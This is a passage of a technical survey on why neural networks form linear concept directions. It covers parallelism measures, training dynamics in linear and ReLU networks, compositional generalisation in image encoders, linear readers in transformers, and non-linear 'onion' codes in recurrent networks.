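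For four words and all nine kinds of context in the model of royalty and gender, the patterns are:

| Pattern | king | queen | man | woman | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| royalty | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| gender | + | − | + | − | 1.73 |
| mixed | + | − | − | + | 1 |

The mixed pattern gives "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" opposite signs in one coordinate, as it did for word vectors. The parallelism of gender is therefore (1.73 − 1)/(1.73 + 1), or 0.27. The mixed pattern comes only from the four contexts that reveal both concepts and leave one possible word. Without those contexts, the pattern's strength is zero and the parallelism is 1.

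Jiang and colleagues' theorems cover only contexts that reveal a single concept, which excludes the contexts that weaken the alignment. Their simulations included such contexts, but a model with only as many dimensions as concepts has little room for mixed patterns. In two dimensions, the representations of the four words above can encode only royalty and gender, and the parallelism is 1. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of dimensions only downwards, so they did not test this calculation's prediction that extra dimensions reduce parallelism. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, a case that *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) does not resolve.

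### Why the strongest patterns come first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also studied the order in which training learns the patterns. Under a squared loss and from a very small initialization, the patterns emerge one after another, as they do in word vectors, each taking a time inversely proportional to its final strength. Royalty and gender would therefore emerge in about 58 per cent of the time the mixed pattern takes. Until the mixed pattern emerges, the parallelism is close to 1, so stopping early would preserve it.

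A two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy on sentences about organisms learned distinctions in a similar order. It separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer distinctions, such as which animals live in water, between the 40th and the 200th. In larger samples of text, as with word vectors, single patterns rarely matched concepts that people would name. Categories such as past-tense verbs appeared only in combinations of five to seven patterns.

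The proof of this timing holds only for the squared loss. In *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) solved a case with cross-entropy, in which each context has exactly one correct next token and the number of tokens is a power of two. The softmax normally mixes the patterns together during training, but they found a starting arrangement, built from tables of +1 and −1 called Hadamard matrices, in which the patterns stay fixed and only their strengths change. With four tokens, the patterns are the same royalty, gender and mixed patterns as before.

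Garrod and colleagues proved that training from such a start always ends with all the patterns equally strong, which places the words at equal distances from one another, an arrangement called neural collapse. The mixed pattern is then as strong as the gender pattern, so the parallelism is (1 − 1)/(1 + 1), or 0. On this data, gradient descent's bias towards large margins removes concept directions instead of creating them. In the other cases, parallelism arises because many contexts allow the same group of words, such as all the male ones.

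Training can take a long and indirect path to that final arrangement. With eight or more tokens, training from some starting points first moves further away from it. Training can also stay close to other arrangements for an arbitrarily long time, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the logits grow. With four tokens, one of these is the parallelogram with no mixed pattern, in which gender has a parallelism of 1. If the mixed pattern is exactly zero at the start, it stays zero. Garrod and colleagues found that training from the usual small random weights moves away from such arrangements, so these arrangements are unlikely to explain the concept directions in real models.

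### Networks found by evolution

Another way to test the role of gradient descent is to compare it with a different search method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) does this with small networks that each draw one picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, while an evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues converted an evolved network that draws a skull into an equivalent layered network, then used SGD to train a copy from new random weights until its picture looked the same.

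The two networks were very different internally. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye. In the SGD network, symmetry appeared only at the output layer, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". They considered whether it had the same features along directions not aligned with single neurons, but its activations still looked disordered after a change of coordinates.

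These results count against the idea that gradient descent always produces a clean direction for each property of the data, but they are weaker evidence about language models. The skull networks learned to match colours, so they had no softmax and no ruled-out tokens to make the weights grow. The comparison also relied on images of neurons and on weight changes, and did not measure the parallelism of any concept.

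The two cases also differed in more than the search method. SGD had to copy a finished picture, whereas the Picbreeder users had no fixed target and built on one another's discoveries. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce similar disorder, and they warn against concluding that SGD must always do so. Lehman and Stanley (2026) provide some support for this caution in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used gradient descent to train new networks, with an added loss that made the networks copy the evolved kind of representation. These networks forgot less when trained further on only part of the input. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a more general added loss, which rewards activations that a second network can compress.

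Architecture also affects which solutions gradient descent finds. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that on Picbreeder images, gradient descent finds solutions built from reusable parts only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities.

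## Networks trained on shape and colour

Most theorems about gradient descent and concept directions describe a limit that training approaches but never reaches. Yang and colleagues instead calculated parallelism at every moment of training, for a small network trained on red and blue squares and circles. In their solution, parallelism can rise almost to 1 and then fall. Its final value depends on both the inputs and the targets, the outputs the network is trained to produce.

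### Shape, colour and their interaction

The network multiplies an input by a matrix to get an activation, then multiplies the activation by a second matrix, the readout, to get its output. It has no non-linear step. Training reduces the squared error between the output and the target, plus a small penalty on the size of the readout's weights.

Let *s* be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let *c* be 1 for red and −1 for blue. We can then write the average vector of each of the four classes as

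*r*(*s*, *c*) = *M* + *s* *S* + *c* *C* + *sc* *I*,

where *M* is the overall mean, *S* the shape part, *C* the colour part and *I* the interaction part. The interaction part is the mixed part from the earlier shape-and-colour example. Its sign, *sc*, follows the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two concepts, so it is the same for red squares and blue circles.

If we change a circle to a square and keep the colour fixed, the vector changes by

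*r*(1, *c*) − *r*(−1, *c*) = 2*S* + 2*c* *I*.

The change is 2(*S* + *I*) for red objects and 2(*S* − *I*) for blue ones. The colour part has cancelled, so a network can represent colour as strongly as it likes without affecting the parallelism of shape. Only the interaction part makes the two changes point in different directions. If *S* and *I* are perpendicular, the earlier formula for parallelism becomes

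α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖*I*‖²/‖*S*‖².

The inputs have a ratio νx, and the targets have a ratio νy. If the target is a pair of labels, one for shape and one for colour, it has no interaction part and νy is 0. If each of the four classes has its own output unit instead, the targets are four perpendicular vectors of equal length, and νy is 1.

### The law for the end of training

To solve for the whole course of training, Yang and colleagues assume that the parts are perpendicular, that the four classes have equally many examples, and that the readout is always the best one for the current activations. Each part of the activations then grows independently of the others. Let *a* be the strength of one part (its squared length, suitably scaled), and let *p* be the product of the same part's strengths in the inputs and in the targets. With a suitable unit of time,

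d*a*/d*t* = *p* *a*/(1 + *a*)².

A weak part grows exponentially, as e^(*pt*). A strong part grows only like √(2*pt*), because the readout already predicts its share of the target well and little error is left to drive learning. Late in training, then, the ratio of the interaction part to the shape part approaches the square root of the ratio of their values of *p*, which is √(νxνy). The final parallelism is therefore

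α = (1 − √(νxνy))/(1 + √(νxνy)).

For example, suppose νx is 0.5 and νy is 0.08. The inputs alone have a parallelism of 0.33, and the targets have 0.85. The square root of 0.5 × 0.08 is 0.2, so the parallelism after training is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

If νy is 0, the final parallelism is exactly 1, whatever the inputs. The interaction part keeps its starting strength while the shape part grows without limit, so the interaction part's effect on the direction becomes negligible. Inputs with no interaction part also give a parallelism of 1, because a linear network cannot create an interaction that its inputs lack.

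With a separate output unit for each class, νy is 1 and the same inputs give a final parallelism of 0.17. If the four inputs are also perpendicular, the parallelism is 0, as in the neural collapse that Garrod and colleagues derived for contexts with one correct next token each. Yang and colleagues note that νy may be substantial in next-token prediction, where each target is a single sample from a distribution. More of the structure then has to come from the inputs.

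### Which tasks produce concept directions

Earlier experiments had already suggested that the training targets produce linear representations. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, scrambled five continuous variables into an input with an effective dimension of almost 200. They then trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about each input. Each answer depended on which side of a randomly placed flat boundary the input fell in the original five-dimensional space.

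The researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from one half of the space and tested it on the other half. When the networks had been trained on only one or two questions, they had discarded most other information and the classifier did poorly. With eight questions, its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent. With nine, a linear regression fitted to only half the space explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in the variables' values, although the networks had learned only from yes-or-no answers.

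Johnston and Fusi also made questions with arbitrary answers by cutting the space into cells and assigning each cell at random to "yes" or "no". Networks trained only on these questions did not recover the variables, but networks trained on 15 flat-boundary questions and 45 arbitrary ones still represented the variables in a largely linear way. The answers to flat-boundary questions are correlated and share about five dimensions, so one set of directions helps with all of them, while each arbitrary question needs its own addition to the representation. In the shape-and-colour example, "Is it a square?" strengthens the shape part of the targets, while a question about the XOR strengthens only the interaction part.

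### Why parallelism can peak and then fall

The growth equation also explains why parallelism need not rise steadily. Initially the activations are a random linear transformation of the inputs, so in a wide network their interaction-to-shape ratio is close to νx. The table shows the earlier example, with νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.08, for two starting strengths of the shape part. One unit of time is how long a weak shape part takes to grow by a factor of e.

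| Time | Parallelism, starting strength 0.001 | Parallelism, starting strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When both parts start small, they grow exponentially, but the shape part grows 25 times as fast. It soon becomes much larger than the interaction part, and parallelism approaches 1. The shape part's growth then slows while the interaction part keeps growing exponentially, so the interaction part gains on it until the ratio reaches 0.2. When both parts start large, the shape part's growth slows almost immediately, and it never gets as far ahead.

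Yang and colleagues proved that the peak approaches 1 as the starting strength shrinks, provided that νxνy is below 1 and parallelism starts below its final value. The time spent near the peak grows with the logarithm of one over the starting strength. In this example, making the starting strength ten times smaller adds roughly 60 units of time. A training run of fixed length could therefore end with nearly perfect parallelism even though the law for unlimited training predicts much less.

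The assumption about the readout matters most early in training, when parallelism peaked in the simplified version. Ordinary gradient descent, which also has to learn the readout, gave different results at that stage but similar ones later. The assumption does not fully explain the peak, because parallelism also rose, fell and then levelled off well below 1 in a deep convolutional network trained on Shapes 3D, the set of rendered scenes.

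A further test used small ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections, on the same images. Each combination of shape and colour had 1,000 examples, with random object sizes and orientations and random floor and wall colours. Across 20 runs per setting, larger starting weights led to a lower peak, as predicted. The agreement is only qualitative, because these networks violate most of the theory's assumptions.

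### Parallelism across layers

For a linear network with *L* hidden layers, Yang and colleagues assume that each part grows by the same factor at every layer. At the end of training, the ratio at layer *l* is then

ν(*l*) = νx^(1 − *l*/(*L*+1)) · νy^(*l*/(*L*+1)).

On a logarithmic scale, the ratio moves in equal steps from its value in the inputs towards its value in the targets. In the running example, a network with two hidden layers has a parallelism of 0.57 in the first and 0.74 in the second. With six hidden layers, parallelism reaches 0.81 in the last, and it stays at or below the targets' 0.85 at any depth. Deeper ResNets also ended with higher parallelism, and in a ResNet of depth eight it increased from layer to layer.

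The formula can give a steady rise across layers, or a steady fall if the targets have more interaction than the inputs, but not a peak in the middle layers, where experiments on language models often find the clearest linear structure.

In *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) give a different reason why linear structure would increase with depth. They measure target linearity, the share of the variation in the targets that a linear function of a layer's activations can explain. In a trained network, the layers after a given point must do whatever non-linear processing the task still requires. Few layers remain near the output, so the activations there should already be close to a linear function of the target.

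Their theorem is weaker than this reasoning suggests, because it shows only that a lower bound on a stand-in for target linearity rises with depth. Target linearity itself need not rise. The theorem also relies on first-order approximations and on an empirical regularity linking each layer's weights to the gradients of the output. The experiments give more direct evidence. Target linearity increased during training and from layer to layer in four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. In the last layer, it exceeded 0.5 for CIFAR-10 but was only 0.15 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, although training accuracy was above 90 per cent on both.

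Target linearity is a form of linear decodability and does not imply parallelism. Cha and colleagues prove that neural collapse maximises their stand-in measure, but a collapsed network with four separate classes has a parallelism of 0. The measure also covers only the targets, while a language model represents many concepts that never appear as labels.

### Why ReLU networks follow their inputs

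The linear theory predicts a parallelism of 1 whenever the targets have no interaction part. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) had found that parallelism depends heavily on the activation function, the non-linear function a network applies to each weighted sum. The paper compared tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The networks had one hidden layer and sorted four random clusters of inputs into two classes. Both kinds learned the task, but the tanh networks developed high parallelism, while the ReLU networks kept more of the arrangement of the inputs.

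This happens because gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's incoming weights *w* by a multiple of each input *x*, scaled by the slope of the activation function at *w*·*x*. Suppose that a neuron should respond to squares, and that *w*·*x* is currently 2 for a red square and −0.5 for a blue one. The slope of ReLU is 1 for the red square and 0 for the blue one, so only the red square changes the weights and the neuron becomes a detector of red squares. The slope of tanh is 0.07 for the red square and 0.79 for the blue one, so the blue square changes the weights about 11 times as much, which evens out the neuron's responses to the two colours.

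To test whether tanh and ReLU networks differed because tanh levels off at both ends, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1 so that it did too. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero, where training starts, had only a modest effect. The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in convolutional networks trained on photographs.

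The hidden representation also depends on how easily a linear boundary can separate the classes in the input. When the task was a pure XOR, neither tanh nor ReLU networks achieved high parallelism in their single hidden layer. As Alleman and colleagues moved the clusters to make the classes more separable, tanh networks switched abruptly to following the targets, while ReLU networks changed gradually. A lot of noise in the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

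Yang and colleagues derived a similar contrast for infinitely wide networks. With a smooth S-shaped function, the final parallelism stays close to the linear law. For ReLU, they solved a case in which shape and colour are equally strong and νy is 0. The final parallelism, measured before the non-linear step, is 1 only if νx is at most 1. It is about 0.2 at νx = 2.7 and −0.33 at 6.5, and it tends to −1 as νx grows. A linear network would reach 1 in all these cases. The limit on νx is higher for a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant instead of setting them to 0. If the constant is 0.5, the limit is 9.

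These results are compatible with a theorem in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025). It covers two-layer ReLU networks that output a separate label for each concept and are trained with a penalty on the size of all weights. At every global minimum of the loss, the hidden layer has a parallelism of 1, for any number of concepts. The theorem covers inputs ranging from mutually perpendicular (νx = 1) to aligned with the labels (νx = 0), which is within the limit that Yang and colleagues found for ReLU. It also applies only to networks that reach a global minimum, which Alleman and colleagues' ReLU networks may not have done.

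### Before and after the non-linearity

An activation function also affects parallelism directly. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is *s* + *c*, which is 2 for a red square, 0 for a blue square, 0 for a red circle and −2 for a blue circle. Changing a circle to a square adds 2 to the sum for both colours. After ReLU, the change still adds 2 for red objects but nothing for blue ones, because ReLU replaces −2 with 0.

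Yang and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks with normally distributed weighted sums, ReLU, leaky ReLU and the S-shaped function cannot strengthen parallelism and generally weaken it. For example, if shape and colour are equally strong and do not interact, ReLU reduces parallelism from 1 to 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47.

Assuming normally distributed sums excludes some arrangements that training might find. If every neuron responds to shape alone or to colour alone, ReLU changes each neuron's response in the same way in every context, so parallelism stays at 1. This is one way for a ReLU layer to reach the minimum that Wang and colleagues describe.

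To test the prediction in large transformers, Yang and colleagues removed one non-linear step from trained models. In the block just before the activations they measured, they replaced GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with a function that leaves its input unchanged. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the parallelism of shape on the Shapes 3D images improved or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, parallelism increased for all 18 bilingual concepts they measured, such as English to Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. Linear probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

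These results agree with the prediction but do not test the theorem directly. The proof does not cover GELU, and the measurements come from the residual stream, which contains the output of many earlier blocks. Removing the GELU also changes both what its block computes and how much the block distorts.

### Generalising to unseen combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from a successful model and work out what its representations must look like. They consider a fixed image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector, and train a linear classifier for each concept on these vectors. The training data contain only some combinations of the concepts, and rules specify which subsets are allowed. They impose three conditions:

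- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concepts, some region of the space receives that combination of labels from the classifiers.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any allowed subset label every combination correctly, including the unseen ones.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different allowed subsets give the same probabilities for every input.

For concepts with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the paper proves that the conditions require each vector to be a sum of one part per concept, so the parallelism of every concept is 1. The difference vectors of different concepts must also be perpendicular. Conversely, this geometry guarantees generalisation in the same setting.

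We can illustrate the proof idea with two shapes and two colours, where any three of the four combinations form an allowed training set. Gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which we can scale so that the training points nearest the boundary score 1 or −1. If the training set is a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, the red square is the only square, so it is one of the nearest points and scores 1. Each combination is the only one of its shape in some training set, and by stability its score is the same for all training sets, so both squares always score 1 and both circles always score −1. Changing the colour therefore never changes the shape score, so the colour differences are perpendicular to the shape classifier's weights.

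Max-margin weights also point along the shortest line from one class to the other. For the classifiers from all the training sets to agree, the segment between the two squares must be the segment between the two circles, shifted along the weights. Adding the same vector must then turn the red circle into the red square and the blue circle into the blue square. (The segments could also match with the colours swapped, but then no linear classifier could separate red from blue.) This vector is parallel to the weights, so it is perpendicular to the colour differences.

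When the four points are equally spaced, as in neural collapse, a classifier can fail on a combination it wasn't trained on. Suppose the red square is at (1, 1, 1), the blue square at (1, −1, −1), the red circle at (−1, 1, −1) and the blue circle at (−1, −1, 1). A max-margin shape classifier trained without the blue square has weights proportional to (2, 1, 1). It gives the blue square a score of −1/3, which labels it a circle, although a classifier trained on all four points would label it correctly.

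### Tests on image encoders

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in three families of encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They averaged the vectors of all images that share a concept value, such as "red", and tested how well sums of these averages reproduced the individual vectors. The sums explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The researchers measured this only in the directions that linear classifiers for the concepts use, after rescaling those directions to have equal variance.

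Difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts. In an encoder with random weights, the vectors were also more similar within concepts than across them, but the similarity across concepts was higher, at 0.32. Training therefore seems to move the directions of different concepts closer to perpendicular, though directions within a concept are still far from perfectly parallel.

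Classifiers trained on 10 per cent of the combinations were also more accurate on unseen combinations when sums of concept averages explained more of the variation in an encoder's vectors. A link like this is almost inevitable, because a linear classifier transfers easily between vectors that share the same additive parts.

### Whether a requirement can be an explanation

The theorem describes the structure an encoder must have if classifiers generalise this well from it, but does not show that training will produce such an encoder. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained from scratch may not meet the conditions. In practice, an encoder is trained once, on one dataset. This training does not compare classifiers trained on different subsets of the combinations, so gradient descent does not directly push them to agree.

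Selection could partly explain why published encoders have additive vectors. Researchers keep and publish encoders that generalise well, so the published ones would tend to have this structure however it arose. Selection would not explain how training produced the structure in any of them.

The networks trained on shape and colour also show that linear representations can form without a need to generalise. Their training data includes all four combinations, leaving none unseen, yet parallelism approaches 1 when the targets have no interaction part. In synthetic experiments by Uselis and colleagues, additive and perpendicular parts emerged under standard classification losses, especially with many concepts. Explaining that result requires an account of how the parts grow during training, like the one Yang and colleagues give for the linear network.

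## Networks with linear and non-linear readers

In the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, the linear classifiers are added from outside to a finished encoder. A transformer has its own linear readers, since every layer begins by multiplying its input from the residual stream by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues argue that this favors representing concepts as directions, because a later layer can use a direction immediately, while any other format requires extra work.

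### Reading a concept in one step

The residual stream has three kinds of reader. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, multiplies the activation at each token by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another's key determine how much of the second token's value the head moves to the first. An MLP, the two-layer block that accompanies attention in each layer, computes *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h*), where *h* is the activation and σ is a function such as ReLU. The unembedding multiplies the last activation by a matrix to get the logits.

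Suppose that *h* = *x* *d* + *r*, where *x* is how strongly a concept is present, *d* is its direction and *r* is everything else. A neuron in the MLP with incoming weights *w* then receives

*w*·*h* = *x* (*w*·*d*) + *w*·*r*.

If *w* is perpendicular to everything in *r*, the neuron receives a fixed multiple of *x*, whatever else the activation contains. Elhage and colleagues call a concept that a neuron can read this way "linearly accessible". They point out that a neuron could not select a non-linearly stored concept in a single step.

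They give two further reasons to expect directions. A neuron that compares its input with a template of weights responds more strongly the better the match, so a layer also most naturally produces a direction multiplied by a strength. Directions may also help a network generalise, since a later layer that has learned to use a concept in one context can use it in others. These intuitions about efficiency do not prove that training must produce directions.

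### The cost of an XOR

Suppose instead that a network stores a concept in two coordinates, *a* and *b*, each of which is 1 or −1, and that the concept is present when they differ. It is present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and absent at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the two "present" points score *w*₁ − *w*₂ and *w*₂ − *w*₁, which add up to 0. The scores of the two "absent" points also add up to 0. No threshold can separate the two pairs, because the pair above it would then have a larger total than the pair below it.

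Two ReLU neurons can solve the problem, since ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) is 2 when the coordinates differ and 0 when they match. But the MLP's second matrix computes this sum, so any computation that depends on the concept must happen in a later layer. The network could avoid recomputing the sum by writing it to the residual stream, but the concept would then have a direction there.

Queries, keys and values are even more restricted, because they are linear functions of the activation. *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* (2026) gives the example of a head that should respond to "anger and question". If each feature contributes 1, the sum reaches 2 only when both are present, so a threshold between 1 and 2 could detect the combination. A query has no threshold, so anger alone produces half the response. An earlier MLP therefore has to compute the combination and give it its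 own dimension.

Non-linear codes do have one advantage, which is that they can save space. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues pack two numbers *x* and *y*, both between 0 and 1, into a single number. With three segments, the formula is

*t* = (⌊3*x*⌋ + *y*)/3,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If *x* is 0.5 and *y* is 0.6, *t* is 1.6/3, or 0.53. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.6 again. The 1 shows that *x* is in the middle third of its range, and the 0.6 is *y*. If we guess that *x* is at the centre of its third, the average squared error is 1/108, compared with 1/12 in total if *t* held only one of the numbers or their average.

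As *t* rises from 0 to 1, however, *y* climbs from 0 to 1 three times, dropping back to 0 in between, so no weighted sum of *t* recovers *y*. A ReLU network can only approximate the drops with steep slopes, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that packing and unpacking would take about 36 neurons. They suspect that this scheme would be hard to learn by gradient descent, and think it is probably worthwhile only when a network has to carry information through many layers before using it.

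### Attention scores and normalisation

A transformer reads its activations both linearly and non-linearly. An attention score is the inner product of a query and a key, so it multiplies weighted sums of one token's activation by weighted sums of another's, or of the same token's when it attends to itself. If the query contains *a* and the key contains −*b*, where *a* and *b* are each ±1, the score −*ab* is 1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, so a head can use an XOR to select which tokens to copy from, though what it copies from each is a linear function of that token's activation.

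Normalisation can also change how strongly a concept affects a reader from one context to another. Before each reader, many transformers subtract the average of the activation's entries and divide by their standard deviation, which depends on everything the activation contains. If a concept contributes 2 to a weighted sum before this division, and the standard deviation is 1 in one context and 4 in another, the reader receives 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The sign is the same, but a reader with a threshold of 1 would not respond to the concept in the second context.

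*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to the idea of a "linear read". Although an MLP starts with a matrix, it is not linear and can approximate complicated functions. Adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer changes the contributions of all later layers in ways that no simple formula predicts.

The objection is correct that a transformer can use non-linear codes, since an MLP with enough neurons can read an XOR or a packed number. The remaining argument is that these codes take more resources to read, and only experiments can establish whether training avoids them for that reason. The same note suggests that residual connections may make additive changes easier to learn, which would be a separate reason for training to favour directions.

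### A theorem about linear interfaces

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make the stronger claim that the architecture makes linear structure necessary. Their theorem applies to "communicable" concepts. A concept *f* is communicable if at least two contexts share a value of it and a weighted sum of some linear reader's outputs gives its value in every context. If the reader's matrix is *W*, there must be weights φ such that

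φ·*W* *h*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*)) for every context *c*,

where *g* assigns a number to each value of the concept. The theorem states that for any such concept there is a subspace, the same for all contexts, that contains the part of each activation relevant to the concept.

To prove it, let *w* = *W*ᵀφ, so that *w*·*h*(*c*) = *g*(*f*(*c*)). If two contexts have the same value, their activations have the same inner product with *w* and differ only in directions perpendicular to it. Every activation then splits into two parts:

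*h*(*c*) = [*g*(*f*(*c*))/‖*w*‖²] *w* + η(*c*), with *w*·η(*c*) = 0.

The first part depends only on the concept and always lies along *w*. Saurez and colleagues also show that normalisation maps each fixed direction to another fixed direction, so only the multiplier varies between contexts. The exception is a direction whose entries are all equal, because subtracting the average removes it.

The definition of "communicable" already assumes linear decodability, so the theorem shows only that a weighted sum responds to the part of the activation along its own weights, which is true of any activations. The theorem provides a direction for reading a concept but does not imply parallelism. In the earlier drawing of red and blue shapes, the parallelism of shape was −0.6, but shape still meets the definition with (1, 0) as its fixed direction, because those weights give −1 for both circles and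 1 for both squares.

The architecture guarantees the missing assumption only at the unembedding, and only for concepts that determine the odds between two tokens, as in the softmax argument. Elsewhere, a concept can pass through a linear map without being linearly decodable. For example, an attention head could copy both coordinates of the XOR code to another token, where a later MLP decodes them. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues also assumes linear classifiers, but it is less circular because it adds the demanding condition that they transfer to unseen combinations, and derives parallelism from that condition.

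Saurez and colleagues also tested their ideas on language models, predicting that the activation for a word such as "France" would point in the direction that also represents France in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, between 86 and 98 per cent of attention heads, depending on the dataset, placed class words closer to examples of their own class than to examples of other classes. Without any training, the activations for class words could be used to sort animals into six groups with 84 per cent accuracy and sentences into six emotions with 52 per cent. Both accuracies come from the best of the model's 1,024 heads, so a typical head would do worse. Every model in the tests has linear readers, so the results cannot show that those readers caused the directions.

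### Replacing the linear output

To isolate the reader's effect, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with an MLP in place of the linear output. The task was division modulo a prime number, in which only remainders matter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines *a*/*b* as *a* times the inverse of *b*, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *b*. Modulo 7, the inverse of 4 is 2, because 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. So 5/4 is 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3.

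A network can solve this task with a circle. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. If we place the numbers around a circle in that order, 4 is four steps after 1, so dividing by 4 means going back four steps. Going back four steps from 5 gives 3, the right answer.

A linear output can read such a circle. Suppose that the network's activation is (cos θ, sin θ) and that a candidate answer at angle γ has the unembedding (cos γ, sin γ). Its logit is

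cos θ cos γ + sin θ sin γ = cos(θ − γ),

which is largest for the candidate at the same angle as the activation.

Saurez and colleagues used the modulus 97. The MLP output reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out questions. A linear probe, trained on the same activations without influencing the network, reached about 20 per cent. The number embeddings did not form a circle. With other random seeds, some networks did form a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

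Guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time, so even the failed probe recovered some information. The experiment shows that a network with a non-linear reader can work well with activations from which a linear probe gets most answers wrong. It is much weaker evidence that linear readers produce the circle, because Saurez and colleagues report no matching run with a linear output. We can predict the probe's accuracy in such a run, since a linear output with 95 per cent accuracy would itself be a linear probe with that accuracy, but we don't know how often the circle would have formed.

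The correlation across seeds cannot fill this gap. All the runs had an MLP output, so the type of output cannot explain why only some formed a circle. The correlation shows that a probe can read the answer when there is a circle, which already follows from the cosine formula.

In the nearest comparison, *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with an ordinary linear output on multiplication modulo 113. When the numbers were listed in their usual order, the embeddings seemed to use waves of every frequency about equally, and no MLP neuron had more than 85 per cent of its variation at a single frequency. When they were listed in the order of the powers of 3, only four frequencies stood out in the embeddings, and 496 of the 512 neurons exceeded that threshold. This code appeared with about 80 per cent of random seeds, so a linear output may not guarantee it either.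 We can't compare this rate directly with the one from the division experiment, because the operation, depth and modulus all differ.

In the division runs, too, an analysis that lists the numbers in the wrong order can miss a circle, and Saurez and colleagues do not state which order they used. The probe's low accuracy is the firmer result because it does not depend on the order.

The low accuracy could also mean that the transformer leaves the last part of the division to the MLP output, which adds another stage of computation. The transformer's activations would then contain the information needed to work out the answer, but not yet the answer itself in any format. Uselis and colleagues handle non-linear outputs by counting every layer before the final matrix as part of the encoder. By that convention, the representation to examine is the hidden layer of the MLP output, from which a linear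 reader gets the answer right 95 per cent of the time.

A non-linear reader can also favour linear structure if its input is a sum of representations. In the toy model of *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), the network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes only the sum to an MLP. The pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 need the same output. One simple way to do this is to make the two sums of embeddings equal, which makes the vector from 1 to 2 the same as the vector from 3 to 4.

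### A sequence stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of a network that learns a code no linear probe can read, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector, its state. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose gates control how much each new token changes each coordinate of the state. The task was to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network received each symbol it produced as its next input.

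In a small example of the code, there are two symbols, + and −, with values 1 and −1, and the state is the first symbol's value plus 0.4 times the second's.

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| − − | −1.4 |
| − + | −0.6 |
| + − | 0.6 |
| + + | 1.4 |

The sign of the state gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates as the state increases, so no single threshold can recover it. But after producing the first symbol, the network can subtract that symbol's value, which leaves 0.4 or −0.4, and the sign of this remainder gives the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because each output peels off a layer. For longer sequences, the scales continue as 0.16, 0.064 and so on. The scales after the first add up to less than 0.67, so the first symbol always determines the sign of the state. A toy network with this rule built in learned to repeat sequences perfectly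 in all five runs.

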